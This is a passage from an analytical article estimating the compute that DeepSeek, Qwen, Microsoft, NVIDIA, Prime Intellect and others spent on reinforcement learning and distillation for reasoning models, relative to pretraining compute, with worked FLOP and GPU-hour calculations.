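DeepSeek's terminology may explain the error. Guo and colleagues give R1-Zero's "training batch size" as 512, which is a count of rollouts, not questions. If the 1,024 in DeepSeek's earlier work was also a number of rollouts, it already included the 64 answers to each question, and Erdil should not have multiplied by 64 again. Without the extra factor of 64, his inputs give 33 billion tokens, 9.7 × 10^21 FLOP and a ratio of 0.3%. This is close to the count from the disclosed settings, which suggests that his readings of the graphs were sound.

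In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* repeated the figures of 6 × 10^23 FLOP, 2 trillion tokens and 20% of pretraining, but noted that the estimate had many uncertainties. It used R1 as a possible baseline for the reasoning training of OpenAI's o1, which had similar benchmark scores, so the error in the R1 estimate could also affect guesses about o1. The *Nature* paper appeared four months later, but in November 2025 Epoch AI's January article still gave 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP, without a correction.

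### Checking the counts against the hardware

The disclosed GPU-hours give a test that doesn't depend on the batch size or the rollout length. At the 16-bit peak speed that Denain and Wu use for the H800, the most that R1-Zero's chips could have computed is:

101,000 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14 = 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP

Erdil's estimate is 1.7 times this maximum. DeepSeek used 8-bit arithmetic for much of V3's pretraining, and chips run faster at that precision, which would raise the maximum to 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The estimate exceeds even that figure by 11%, and no real run keeps its chips at peak speed the whole time, so the estimate must be too high at either precision.

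The table below shows what share of the peak each count implies.

| Count for R1-Zero | FLOP | r | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2025 | 6.1 × 10^23 | 19% | 170% | 111% |
| 5,000 tokens, k = 8 | 7.9 × 10^21 | 0.2% | 2.2% | 1.4% |
| 8,000 tokens, k = 8 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 0.4% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| 8,000 tokens, k = 12 | 1.9 × 10^22 | 0.6% | 5.3% | 3.4% |
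| 12,000 tokens, k = 12 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 0.9% | 7.9% | 5.2% |

We can also estimate FLOP from GPU-hours and an assumed utilization. Denain and Wu assume 5–20% utilization for reinforcement learning in their main text, which gives 1.8 × 10^22 to 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.5% to 2.2% of pretraining. The 1–10% in their appendix gives 0.1% to 1.1%. The estimate from the rollout count falls within the appendix range, and its upper part also falls within the main-text range. If R1-Zero had matched the efficiency of V3's pretraining, r would be 3.8% in FLOP, the same as in GPU-hours. Reinforcement learning rarely gets near that efficiency, so the true figure is very likely well below 3.8%.

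Erdil had rejected a utilization of 5% of the 8-bit peak as unrealistically low, but the disclosed figures imply about 2% to 3%, if rollouts averaged 8,000 tokens. He was still right that reinforcement learning cost far less than pretraining, because the run used far fewer FLOP than he thought. He overestimated the FLOP almost fiftyfold and the utilization about tenfold. These errors partly cancelled out, so his estimate of R1-Zero's GPU-hours was only about five times too high. His estimate of $1 million for all of R1's post-training was 3.4 times the $294,000 that DeepSeek later reported.

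### Why the chips did so little arithmetic

A utilization of a few percent fits the way DeepSeek organized the run. DeepSeek made 16 updates for each round of 8,192 rollouts, so the 10,400 updates required 650 rounds of generation. The run lasted about 198 hours, or about 18 minutes per round.

If rollouts average 8,000 tokens, a round contains 66 million tokens. The 512 chips would need less than two minutes for the reference pass and all 16 updates if they ran at 35% of their 16-bit peak, the utilization reached in V3's pretraining. Generation and switching between phases would take the other 16 minutes. Generation requires about 10^19 FLOP, so the chips would run at roughly 2% of their peak during that time.

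The longest rollouts alone could take up much of the average 16-minute round. DeepSeek served R1 at 50 tokens per second. At that speed, a rollout of 32,768 tokens takes 11 minutes, and one of 65,536 takes 22, longer than the average round. Most rollouts are much shorter, so many chips would have been mostly idle while the last few finished. Each chip also started with only 16 rollouts, a small batch for keeping its arithmetic units busy.

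DeepSeek tried to reduce these delays in several ways. Guo and colleagues describe a component of V3 that predicts more than one token ahead, so that the model can check a short draft in a single pass instead of generating each token separately. They say this sped up generation and greatly shortened the time for the longest samples. The software also ran code tests and answer checks alongside other work, so the chips didn't have to wait for them. But after each phase, the software moved the models from the chips' memory to system memory or disk to make room for the next phase, which took time but added no FLOP.

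The cost table doesn't divide the 101,000 hours among these activities, so this breakdown is only a plausible reconstruction. But it explains how r can be 3.8% in GPU-hours and about 0.4% in FLOP for the same run.

### R1's own training

The cost table gives 41,000 GPU-hours for R1's own training, without separating its two rounds of fine-tuning from its two rounds of reinforcement learning.

The second, much larger fine-tuning is the easiest to estimate. Guo and colleagues report 804,745 samples with an average of 5,355 tokens, and two to three passes over the data. One pass covers 4.3 billion tokens and takes about 9.6 × 10^20 FLOP, so the fine-tuning took between 1.9 × 10^21 and 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP. Erdil had assumed 800,000 samples of 8,000 tokens and two passes, which gives 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP. That is within the range, and he was right to call this compute negligible next to pretraining.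 At 35% utilization, the fine-tuning would have needed about 1,500 to 2,300 of the 41,000 GPU-hours.

This leaves some 39,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues report 1,700 steps for the second round but give no number for the first, which used the same batch size as R1-Zero and a limit of 32,768 tokens. At R1-Zero's rate of a little under 10 GPU-hours per step, R1's two rounds would have had about 4,000 steps in total, 2,300 of them in the first. With a mean of 8,000 tokens per response and k = 8, the 4,000 steps would take 4.9 × 10^21 FLOP.

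| What the count includes | FLOP | r in FLOP | GPU-hours | r in GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 1.3 × 10^22 | 0.4% | 101,000 | 3.8% |
| R1's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | about 7 × 10^21 | 0.2% | 41,000 | 1.5% |
| Both, without creating the fine-tuning data | about 2 × 10^22 | 0.6% | 142,000 | 5.3% |

The figure for R1's training is less certain than the one for R1-Zero because it depends on the additional assumption that a step took equally long in both training runs. Fine-tuning accounts for about a third of R1's FLOP in this estimate but only about 5% of its GPU-hours.

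The ratio for R1 depends on whether R1-Zero's training is counted. R1 doesn't use R1-Zero's weights, so the second row is the right one for counting only the training that shaped R1's weights. But the cold-start examples came from R1-Zero, so another developer repeating the process from V3-Base would need both runs. With both runs included, r is about 0.6% in FLOP. The GPU-hour ratio is 5.3%, or 5.5% with the 5,000 hours spent creating the fine-tuning data.

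### What the $294,000 covers

DeepSeek's total drew wide attention because it was so low. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* describes it as the company's first published estimate of R1's training costs. The total covers only the three items in the cost table. DeepSeek calculated it from GPU-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 each, rather than from its actual spending. At the $1.50 to $3.00 that Denain and Wu consider plausible, the same GPU-hours would cost between $220,000 and $441,000.

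The largest cost missing from the $294,000 headline figure is pretraining the base model, V3. That would cost $5.3 million at the same rental price, so pretraining and the listed post-training together come to $5.6 million, 19 times the headline figure. The $294,000 is the cost of turning a base model that DeepSeek already had into R1. It's useful to anyone who wants to do the same with a downloaded copy of V3-Base, but it greatly understates the cost of building R1 from scratch.

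The table also leaves out preparatory work. Guo and colleagues mention that DeepSeek first experimented with a smaller model of 30 billion parameters on Nvidia A100 chips, and that the promising results gave it the confidence to scale up. They don't say how many GPU-hours this took. The table has no entry for the smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, a separate reinforcement learning run on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, or the tests comparing GRPO with PPO.

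The 41,000 GPU-hours may or may not include training the helpfulness and safety reward models for R1's last round of reinforcement learning. The helpfulness model has the same architecture as R1. DeepSeek trained it on 66,000 pairs of responses and the safety model on 106,000 single responses, both in one pass with at most 8,192 tokens per sequence. Even if every response had reached that length and the safety model were equally large, training both would have taken only about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, or 2% of the total for R1-Zero and R1.

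The $294,000 also excludes salaries, the annotators who rewrote and checked the cold-start examples, and failed runs. The failed runs and experiments could well have cost more than the final runs. At the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, final runs accounted for 9.6% to 22.6% of spending on research compute. If the same range applied to R1, DeepSeek would have spent $1.3 million to $3.1 million on research compute in total, still less than the cost of pretraining V3.

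## QwQ and Qwen3: bounds on undisclosed budgets

Alibaba's Qwen team has published how much text it used to pretrain its models, but very little about the size of its reinforcement learning runs. The denominator of r is therefore easy to calculate for QwQ and Qwen3, but the numerator has to be estimated from scenarios and comparisons with better-documented runs.

### The pretraining totals

QwQ's base model is Qwen2.5-32B. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes a pretraining dataset of 18 trillion tokens, and the Qwen team doubled this to 36 trillion for Qwen3. The rule C = 6ND gives these totals:

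| Base model | Active parameters | Tokens | Pretraining FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32.5 billion | 18 trillion | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 36 trillion | 6.9 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 |

The total for Qwen2.5-32B assumes one full pass over the dataset, because the Qwen team didn't give token counts for each model size. The flagship, Qwen3-235B-A22B, has seven times as many parameters as Qwen3-32B but took about 30% less compute, because only 22 billion of them are active.

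### What Alibaba disclosed about QwQ

Two models go by the name QwQ. The Qwen team released QwQ-32B-Preview in November 2024 and QwQ-32B in March 2025. The later model is much stronger. It solved 79.5% of the AIME 2024 problems in the Qwen team's own tests, while the preview solved 50.0% in DeepSeek's tests.

*5th March 2025* (Willison, 2025) quotes the announcement of QwQ-32B, in which the Qwen team claims performance comparable to DeepSeek-R1 and credits reinforcement learning on a strong base model. DeepInfra's *QwQ 32B*, a copy of the official model card, lists supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as the post-training stages. It also lists 64 layers and 40 attention heads, the same as Qwen2.5-32B. Alibaba says the team also trained the model to use tools and adapt its reasoning to feedback from its environment, and Alibaba Cloud reports better instruction-following and closer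 alignment with human preferences. The post-training therefore covered more than math and code.

None of this gives the size of the run. Alibaba hasn't published the number of steps, the batch size, the rollout length or the GPU-hours, and NVIDIA, which also hosts it, lists the model's training data as unknown.

### A documented run on the same base

DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-32B to test whether a smaller model could match R1's reasoning without distillation. Guo and colleagues call the resulting model both DeepSeek-R1-Zero-Qwen-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Zero. Each step used 512 rollouts, as in R1-Zero's training, but the length limit stayed at 32,768 tokens throughout. Training lasted "over 10K steps".

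The mean rollout length is missing. R1 used an average of 8,793 thinking tokens on a set of 2024 math contest problems, with fewer than 7,000 on the easy ones and more than 18,000 on the hardest. A mean of 8,000 is therefore a reasonable assumption for the 32-billion-parameter model, though it could easily be off by a factor of two. At 8 FLOP per parameter per token:

10,000 × 512 × 8,000 = 41 billion tokens

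8 × 32.5 billion × 41 billion = 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP

This is 0.3% of the base model's pretraining. Halving the length gives 0.15%, and doubling it gives 0.6%. Counting the reference pass raises each figure by a quarter. If every rollout had reached the length limit, r would still have been about 2%, including the reference pass and attention.

The implications for QwQ depend on the version. R1-Zero-Qwen-32B scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, close to QwQ-32B-Preview, and the two models were within two points of each other on DeepSeek's other tests. A budget of around 0.3% of pretraining compute was therefore enough to reach the preview's level from the same base model, though the Qwen team may have spent more or less.

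QwQ-32B scored more than 30 points higher than DeepSeek's run on AIME 2024, so the run is a much weaker guide to QwQ-32B's budget. The Qwen team may have used far more reinforcement learning than DeepSeek. It may also have used less, because it also fine-tuned the model on worked examples, and good ones can replace many steps of reinforcement learning. If the budget was between a tenth of DeepSeek's and ten times DeepSeek's, r is between 0.03% and 3%.

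Going far beyond that range would take a very large run. For r to reach 10%, QwQ-32B would have had to generate about 1.35 trillion rollout tokens, 33 times as many as in DeepSeek's run. At 5–20% utilization on H800 chips, this would take between 500,000 and 2 million GPU-hours, compared with the 147,000 that DeepSeek listed for R1-Zero and R1 together. At $2 per GPU-hour, the run would cost $1 million to $4 million, which Alibaba could have afforded. But R1 reached about the same AIME score with a small fraction of that compute, so such a large run is unlikely.

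### Qwen3's 170 steps

The Qwen team disclosed more about Qwen3. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* says the reasoning RL stage used 3,995 problems, each with a way to check the answer. The team chose problems that the team had not used in the cold start and that were as hard as possible while still learnable for the model. Over 170 training steps, the flagship model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 70.1% to 85.1%.

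The run could be this short because the model could already reason well at the start. R1-Zero started at 15.6% on the same test and needed 10,400 steps. Qwen3's cold start used worked solutions from QwQ-32B, filtered to remove wrong answers, guesses and repetitive text. Part of Qwen3's reasoning ability therefore came from the compute used for QwQ's reinforcement learning.

The Qwen team does not disclose the batch size or rollout length, saying only that a large batch and many rollouts per problem helped. One pass over 3,995 problems in 170 steps would need only about 24 problems per step, so a large batch implies that training used each problem several times.

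*Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model in the same series, generated about 18,600 tokens per answer on AIME 2024 before any further training. The flagship may need fewer tokens for the same problem, but its training problems were deliberately hard. A mean length between 8,000 and 20,000 tokens per answer seems likely for its training.

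Attention adds a larger share of compute for the flagship than for the dense 32-billion-parameter models, because the flagship has 94 layers with 64 attention heads each but only 22 billion active parameters. If the heads have a size of 128, attention uses as much compute as the rest of the model for a token with about 14,000 tokens of context. Over a whole rollout, it adds 28% to the compute at 8,000 tokens and 70% at 20,000. The scenarios below include attention compute.

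| Scenario | Rollouts per step | Mean length | Rollout tokens | FLOP | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 512 (32 problems × 16) | 8,000 | 0.7 billion | 1.6 × 10^20 | 0.003% |
| Middle | 8,192 (256 × 32) | 15,000 | 21 billion | 5.6 × 10^21 | 0.12% |
| High | 65,536 (1,024 × 64) | 20,000 | 223 billion | 6.7 × 10^22 | 1.4% |

The low scenario uses DeepSeek's batch size for R1-Zero, which hardly fits the description of a large batch. The high scenario uses the batch size that Erdil wrongly assumed for R1. With that batch size, the model would have gone through the problem set 44 times, generating 64 answers per problem on each pass. Neither extreme is likely, but they put the reasoning RL stage below about 1.5% of pretraining compute. The same scenarios give 0.003% to 1.1% for Qwen3-32B, though the Qwen team doesn't say how many steps that model took.

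The team used "off-policy training to improve sample efficiency", which may mean that it trained on the same rollouts more than once. If so, each extra pass would raise these figures by adding 6 FLOP per parameter per token to the 8 assumed here.

Reasoning RL was also only the second of four post-training stages. The third was another round of fine-tuning, and the fourth was RL on more than 20 kinds of task, including instruction-following and tool use. The Qwen team gives no step count for the fourth stage. On some of its tasks, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged the responses against a reference answer. Leaving out attention, this judge uses 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP to read a token, while the flagship uses 1.8 × 10^11 to generate the token and train on it. If the judge read whole rollouts, it would have added about 80% to the compute for those tasks.

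Generating synthetic pretraining text also took a large amount of compute that neither the pretraining nor the post-training total includes. The Qwen team used Qwen2.5 models to generate trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions, instructions and code for Qwen3's pretraining. The pretraining total does include the compute for training on this text. If a 72-billion-parameter model generated it, each trillion tokens took about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, twice the compute in the high scenario for reasoning RL. A 7-billion-parameter model would have needed about a tenth of that.

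This describes Qwen3 as of May 2025. In the report's conclusion, the Qwen team says it plans to put more compute into reinforcement learning, especially for agents that learn from their environment's feedback, so the ratios for later Qwen models could be considerably higher.

### Distillation against reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B

Only Qwen3-32B and the flagship went through all four stages. For the other six models, the Qwen team used distillation in two phases. The student first learns from responses written by a larger model (off-policy distillation). It then writes its own responses, and training moves its token probabilities closer to those of a teacher, either Qwen3-32B or the flagship (on-policy distillation).

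The team compared the second phase against reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B, using only math and code problems. Both runs started from the same off-policy distilled checkpoint. The table shows single-attempt scores, with the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts in brackets.

| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 55.0 (90.0) | 42.8 (83.3) | 42.0 | – |
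| With reinforcement learning | 67.6 (90.0) | 55.5 (83.3) | 52.9 | 17,920 |
| With on-policy distillation | 74.4 (93.3) | 65.5 (86.7) | 60.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better results on all three tests with a tenth of the GPU-hours. A likely reason is that each rollout provides more information. GRPO assigns a single reward to a rollout of 10,000 tokens, whereas in on-policy distillation the teacher provides a target for every token, whether the final answer is right or wrong.

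The Qwen team also concludes from the scores in brackets that distillation widened the range of problems the student could solve, while reinforcement learning didn't. The evidence for this is thin, because each AIME has 30 problems and an increase from 90.0% to 93.3% is only one more problem solved. The gains on a single attempt are much larger and more convincing.

The 17,920 GPU-hours are also the best available evidence of the size of Qwen's reinforcement learning runs. Pretraining Qwen3-8B would take about 1.4 million H800 GPU-hours at 35% utilization, so r in GPU-hours is about 1.3% for reinforcement learning and 0.13% for on-policy distillation. At 5–20% utilization, reinforcement learning would have used between 3.2 × 10^21 and 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.2% to 0.7% of pretraining. These conversions assume H800 chips, which the Qwen team doesn't confirm, and a slower chip would lower the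 FLOP figures in proportion.

At a mean length of 15,000 tokens, this much compute would cover roughly 40 to 160 billion rollout tokens. If the flagship's reasoning RL used that many, its r would be between 0.2% and 0.9%, in the upper half of the scenarios above. This is only a consistency check, because the 8B run may have been much longer than 170 steps.

It's also unclear whether the 1,800 GPU-hours include the teacher's work. The student uses about 6.4 × 10^10 FLOP per token for generation and training. Computing the target probabilities takes the same amount if Qwen3-32B is the teacher, and about 4.4 × 10^10 if the flagship is, so the teacher's share of the arithmetic is between 40% and 50%. Even if the figure excludes the teacher's work, distillation would still take far fewer GPU-hours than reinforcement learning, because the teacher processes tokens in parallel, which uses its chips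 efficiently.

### R1's students

DeepSeek made a similar comparison with a simpler kind of distillation. It fine-tuned six open models for two to three passes over the roughly 800,000 samples it had prepared for R1, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. One of the resulting models, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, has the same base as R1-Zero-Qwen-32B and both QwQ models.

| Model built on Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | r in FLOP |
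|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero-Qwen-32B | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | about 0.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.0 | 90.6 | 54.5 | undisclosed |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 0.05–0.07% |
| QwQ-32B | 79.5 | 98.0 | 65.6 | undisclosed |

MATH-500 contains competition-style math problems, and GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions. The QwQ-32B scores come from the Qwen team and the others from DeepSeek, so small differences may not mean much.

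The distilled model beat R1-Zero-Qwen-32B on every test, using a sixth to a quarter of the FLOP. The gap in GPU-hours was probably larger. The fine-tuning would take 1,300 to 2,000 H800 GPU-hours at 35% utilization, while the reinforcement learning would take 15,000 to 60,000 at 5–20% utilization.

For this kind of distillation, r doesn't depend on the size of the student. Fine-tuning and pretraining both take 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so the parameters cancel and only the token counts remain:

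r = (passes × 4.3 billion) / 18 trillion

Two to three passes give 0.05% to 0.07%. The result is the same for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, whose base comes from the same series.

Reinforcement learning is even less attractive for smaller models. Guo and colleagues found that it did not meaningfully improve the AIME scores of their early base models, a 7-billion-parameter dense model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. These models began to repeat themselves as their responses grew longer. Reinforcement learning did work on Qwen2-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, which reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 after about 10,000 updates. But R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, built on the next version of that model, scored 55.5% after fine-tuning alone.

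### The teacher's share

A distilled model's r is so small partly because the most expensive work happened elsewhere. For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the teacher's compute can be added step by step:

| What the count includes | Total FLOP | Share of Qwen2.5-32B's pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the student | 2 × 10^21 | 0.06% |
| Post-training of R1-Zero and R1 | 2.2 × 10^22 | 0.6% |
| Pretraining of DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 94% |

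If the post-training of R1-Zero and R1 is counted, the distilled model took about twice as much post-training compute as R1-Zero-Qwen-32B. Distillation took less additional compute for DeepSeek because R1 already existed and could supply the same data to all six students. Assigning each student a sixth of R1's post-training compute would give this one an r of about 0.15%, half the figure for direct reinforcement learning.

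The third row helps explain why the distilled model is also better. Its examples came from a model with a much stronger base than its own, whereas R1-Zero-Qwen-32B could only learn from solutions it had found itself. Guo and colleagues regard distillation as economical but caution that going beyond the limits of human intelligence may still take stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. They also say that reinforcement learning after distillation could substantially improve the distilled models, but left that step to other researchers.

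Qwen3 has a longer chain of teacher models. QwQ-32B supplied examples for the cold start of the largest models, which were used as teachers for the smaller ones. Qwen3-8B's own post-training may have taken well under 1% of its pretraining compute, but pretraining the flagship that could serve as its teacher took almost three times as much compute as pretraining Qwen3-8B.

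## Community and third-party reasoning models

Most of the runs below started from another developer's published weights, although Microsoft, MiniMax and the Allen Institute for AI used their own base models.

When one model goes through both stages, the number of parameters cancels out of r in FLOP, as it did for R1's students:

r = (k / 6) × (rollout tokens / pretraining tokens)

At k = 8, a developer has to generate 7.5% as many tokens as the base model was pretrained on to reach an r of 10%. For groups that disclose only GPU-hours, the estimates below assume that GPUs ran at 5–20% of their 16-bit peak speed in reinforcement learning and 35% in pretraining.

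### Phi-4-reasoning-plus and Llama-Nemotron Ultra

In its May 2025 analysis, Epoch AI put the reinforcement learning of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning at under 0.01% of pretraining compute. The figure belongs to a sister model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, since Microsoft made Phi-4-reasoning itself by fine-tuning alone. Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*, describe 90 steps of GRPO on math problems, with 64 problems per step and 8 answers to each. That makes 46,080 rollouts. Epoch AI read a mean length of about 10,000 tokens off a graph and used k = 6:

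46,080 × 10,000 = 460 million tokens

6 × 14 billion × 460 million = 3.9 × 10^19 FLOP

Microsoft pretrained Phi-4 on about 9.8 trillion tokens, which took 8.2 × 10^23 FLOP, so r is 0.005%. Counting generation and the reference model separately (k = 10) raises r to 0.008%. Even if every answer had reached the limit of 31,744 tokens, r would have been about 0.025%, excluding the compute for attention.

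The fine-tuning before the short reinforcement learning run used about 35 times as much compute. Abdin and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 16 billion tokens, mostly reasoning examples written by OpenAI's o3-mini. This training took 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.16% of pretraining compute. Microsoft lists 32 H100 chips for 2.5 days, which implies a utilization of about 20%. The reinforcement learning run still raised the AIME score by more than 10%, but training beyond 90 steps brought no further gain. Abdin and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned model was already near its maximum performance, but note that the length limit may also have held it back.

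NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron Ultra had a far larger run. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) reports about 140,000 H100-hours of reasoning RL, or ten days if all 576 chips ran throughout. Epoch AI assumed 30% utilization and estimated 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 0.4% of the 4 × 10^25 FLOP used to pretrain Llama 3.1 405B, the model NVIDIA started from. At 5–20% utilization, the run took 2.5 × 10^22 to 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP, and r is between 0.06% and 0.25%. The "> 90% utilization of the GPUs" that NVIDIA's engineers mention comes from a passage about fitting the model into memory, so it shouldn't be used in a FLOP estimate.

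Reasoning RL was one of several stages. NVIDIA first used an automated search to cut the 405-billion-parameter model to 253 billion parameters, then trained the smaller model to recover lost quality, using 65 billion tokens of distillation and 88 billion tokens of continued pretraining. Counting only the smaller model's compute, this recovery training took 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP, more than even Epoch AI's estimate for the reasoning RL. The recovery training served mainly to make the model faster to run, and including it would raise r by 0.6 percentage points.

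NVIDIA also fine-tuned the model on answers from DeepSeek-R1 and other models. About 3.9 million of the samples contain reasoning. If they averaged 8,000 tokens, one pass over them took about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, comparable to the compute used for reinforcement learning. *Llama-Nemotron* explains that fine-tuning brought the model close to R1 but not past it, and that reinforcement learning was meant to close the gap. NVIDIA skipped reasoning RL for the two smaller models in the series because distillation did better in early experiments at those sizes and compute was limited.

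### Other documented runs

DeepScaleR, from a team at the University of California, Berkeley, and ProRL, from researchers at NVIDIA, both started from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the smallest of the models distilled from R1. DeepScaleR took about 3,800 A100-hours. The team saved compute by capping rollouts at 8,000 tokens at first, then raising the cap in two steps to 24,000. ProRL tested the effect of training for much longer and on more kinds of task, which took about 16,000 H100-hours.

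Both build on the same base model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The Qwen team pretrained it on 18 trillion tokens, which took about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, excluding some extra pretraining on math. This would take roughly 130,000 GPU-hours on H100s, so r for ProRL is about 12% in GPU-hours. In FLOP, r is much lower, between 2% and 7% at the usual utilization range, and probably at the low end or below, because it is hard to use an H100 fully with a model this small.

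DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero repeated DeepSeek's experiment of applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model Qwen2.5-32B. DAPO, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, scored higher on AIME than DeepSeek's run with half as many updates. If rollouts averaged 4,000 tokens, DAPO's 5,000 updates of 512 rollouts each took about 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.08% of pretraining compute. This estimate excludes the groups of rollouts that DAPO discards because their answers are all right or all wrong, so the full figure is somewhat higher.

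Open-Reasoner-Zero reports needing only a tenth of the steps in DeepSeek's pipeline, but each step used 8,192 rollouts, 16 times as many as DeepSeek's. The run also used PPO, whose second network roughly doubles the arithmetic per token. With 1,000 steps, 4,000 tokens per rollout and k = 16, the run comes to 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.5% of pretraining. It may therefore have used more compute than DeepSeek's run, which came to about 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP.

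MiniMax-M1, from the Chinese company MiniMax, had the largest documented run by a company not already covered. MiniMax reported three weeks of reinforcement learning on 512 H800 chips at a rental cost of $534,700. That is 258,000 GPU-hours, 1.8 times the total DeepSeek listed for R1-Zero and R1. The model has 45.9 billion active parameters. MiniMax pretrained its base on about 11.4 trillion tokens and then added 7.5 trillion more, many of them chosen to improve reasoning. If both count as pretraining, r is about 6% in GPU-hours and 0.9% to 3.5% in FLOP. If the additional 7.5 trillion tokens are left out of both the numerator and the denominator, r rises to about 10% in GPU-hours.

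The Allen Institute for AI publishes its data, code and intermediate checkpoints as well as its weights, so outsiders can check more of the compute count for Olmo 3 than for any other model here. After the first release, the institute extended the reinforcement learning of its 32-billion-parameter model by 21 days on 224 H100 chips, which took 113,000 GPU-hours, and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. The base model was trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens, far fewer than Qwen's, so its pretraining needed only about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, or 850,000 GPU-hours. For the extension alone, r is therefore 13% in GPU-hours and 2% to 8% in FLOP, excluding the original reinforcement learning run.

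### INTELLECT-2: reinforcement learning on volunteers' machines

Prime Intellect, a company that builds open software for reinforcement learning, trained INTELLECT-2 partly on volunteers' computers. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how a trusted cluster computed the updates while the volunteers generated the rollouts. After each update, relay servers sent the volunteers 62 gigabytes of new weights, which took 14 minutes on average. The volunteers kept working during the transfer because the system accepted rollouts from weights at least two steps old. Separate machines checked a sample of the rollouts for signs that a volunteer had used a smaller model or cut an answer short. Checking was up to 100 times faster than generating, so it added little to the compute.

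Each round consisted of 4,096 rollouts, 16 for each of 256 problems, and the cluster made 8 updates from it. Jaghouar and colleagues don't give the number of rounds, but the timing sets a limit. The cluster needed at least 21 minutes per round, and all the runs together lasted two weeks, so there were at most 960 rounds if they ran one after another. The prompts asked for reasoning of up to 10,000 tokens. With that as the mean length, and k = 12 to include a reference pass and a separate pass that recomputes token probabilities, the limit is:

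960 × 4,096 × 10,000 = 39 billion tokens

12 × 32.5 billion × 39 billion = 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP

That is 0.4% of Qwen2.5-32B's pretraining. The two weeks also included a separate experiment with shorter answers, so the released model's share is lower.

One published figure seems to contradict this estimate. Jaghouar and colleagues put the compute spent on generation at about 4.5 times that spent on training, although generating a token takes far fewer FLOP than training on it. If they meant FLOP literally, volunteers generated more than 20 tokens for each one that reached an update, and the limit rises to about 2%. The training software did discard groups in which every answer earned the same reward, but it seems unlikely to have discarded that many tokens. The ratio probably compares the hardware capacity on each side, much like the figure in the Olmo 3 report, which measured how long chips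 were busy. A ratio in GPU-hours would mean little for this run because the volunteers' machines ranged from consumer graphics cards to H100 servers.

INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, which Alibaba had already post-trained. That earlier compute shaped INTELLECT-2's weights, so it belongs in the numerator if r is measured from the original base model. QwQ's post-training compute is known only to be around 0.03% to 3% of pretraining compute, and this uncertainty is larger than all the compute Prime Intellect added.

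The gains over QwQ were small. In Prime Intellect's tests, the AIME 2024 score rose from 76.6% to 78.8% and the LiveCodeBench score from 66.1% to 67.8%, while the instruction-following score fell by about two points. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gains to the extensive reinforcement learning QwQ had already received. They suspect this also made QwQ less stable to train than R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which has the same base model but had only been fine-tuned. The low ratio therefore partly reflects how little QwQ could still gain from a second round of reinforcement learning on similar math and code problems.

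### Does INTELLECT-3 reach a tenth?

Prime Intellect trained its next model on its own cluster, starting from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a base model from the Chinese company Z.ai with 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active. Z.ai reports that it trained the GLM-4.5 series on 23 trillion tokens, which implies pretraining compute of 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 1.3 million GPU-hours on H100-class chips.

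Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) report in *INTELLECT-3* that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, "including multiple ablations", used 512 H200 chips for two months. This comes to about 737,000 GPU-hours, or 55% of the estimate for pretraining. It is an upper bound because the two months include experiments that didn't contribute to the final model.

The first stage, fine-tuning, was a single pass over six datasets totaling 217 billion tokens, about 50 times the size of R1's fine-tuning set. Most of the tokens are reasoning examples written by an updated version of R1. Excluding attention compute, the pass took 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.9% of pretraining compute.

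Attention matters a great deal here. GLM-4.5-Air has 46 layers with 96 attention heads each, so attention uses as much compute as the rest of the model at a context of only about 10,600 tokens. The fine-tuning examples average 36,000 tokens. Including attention raises the total to 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP, or 2.5% of pretraining. (The example counts contain an apparent slip, since 310,000 science examples with 32 billion tokens would average 103,000 tokens each, well above the stage's context limit. The counts for science and tool use look swapped, which doesn't affect the token total.)

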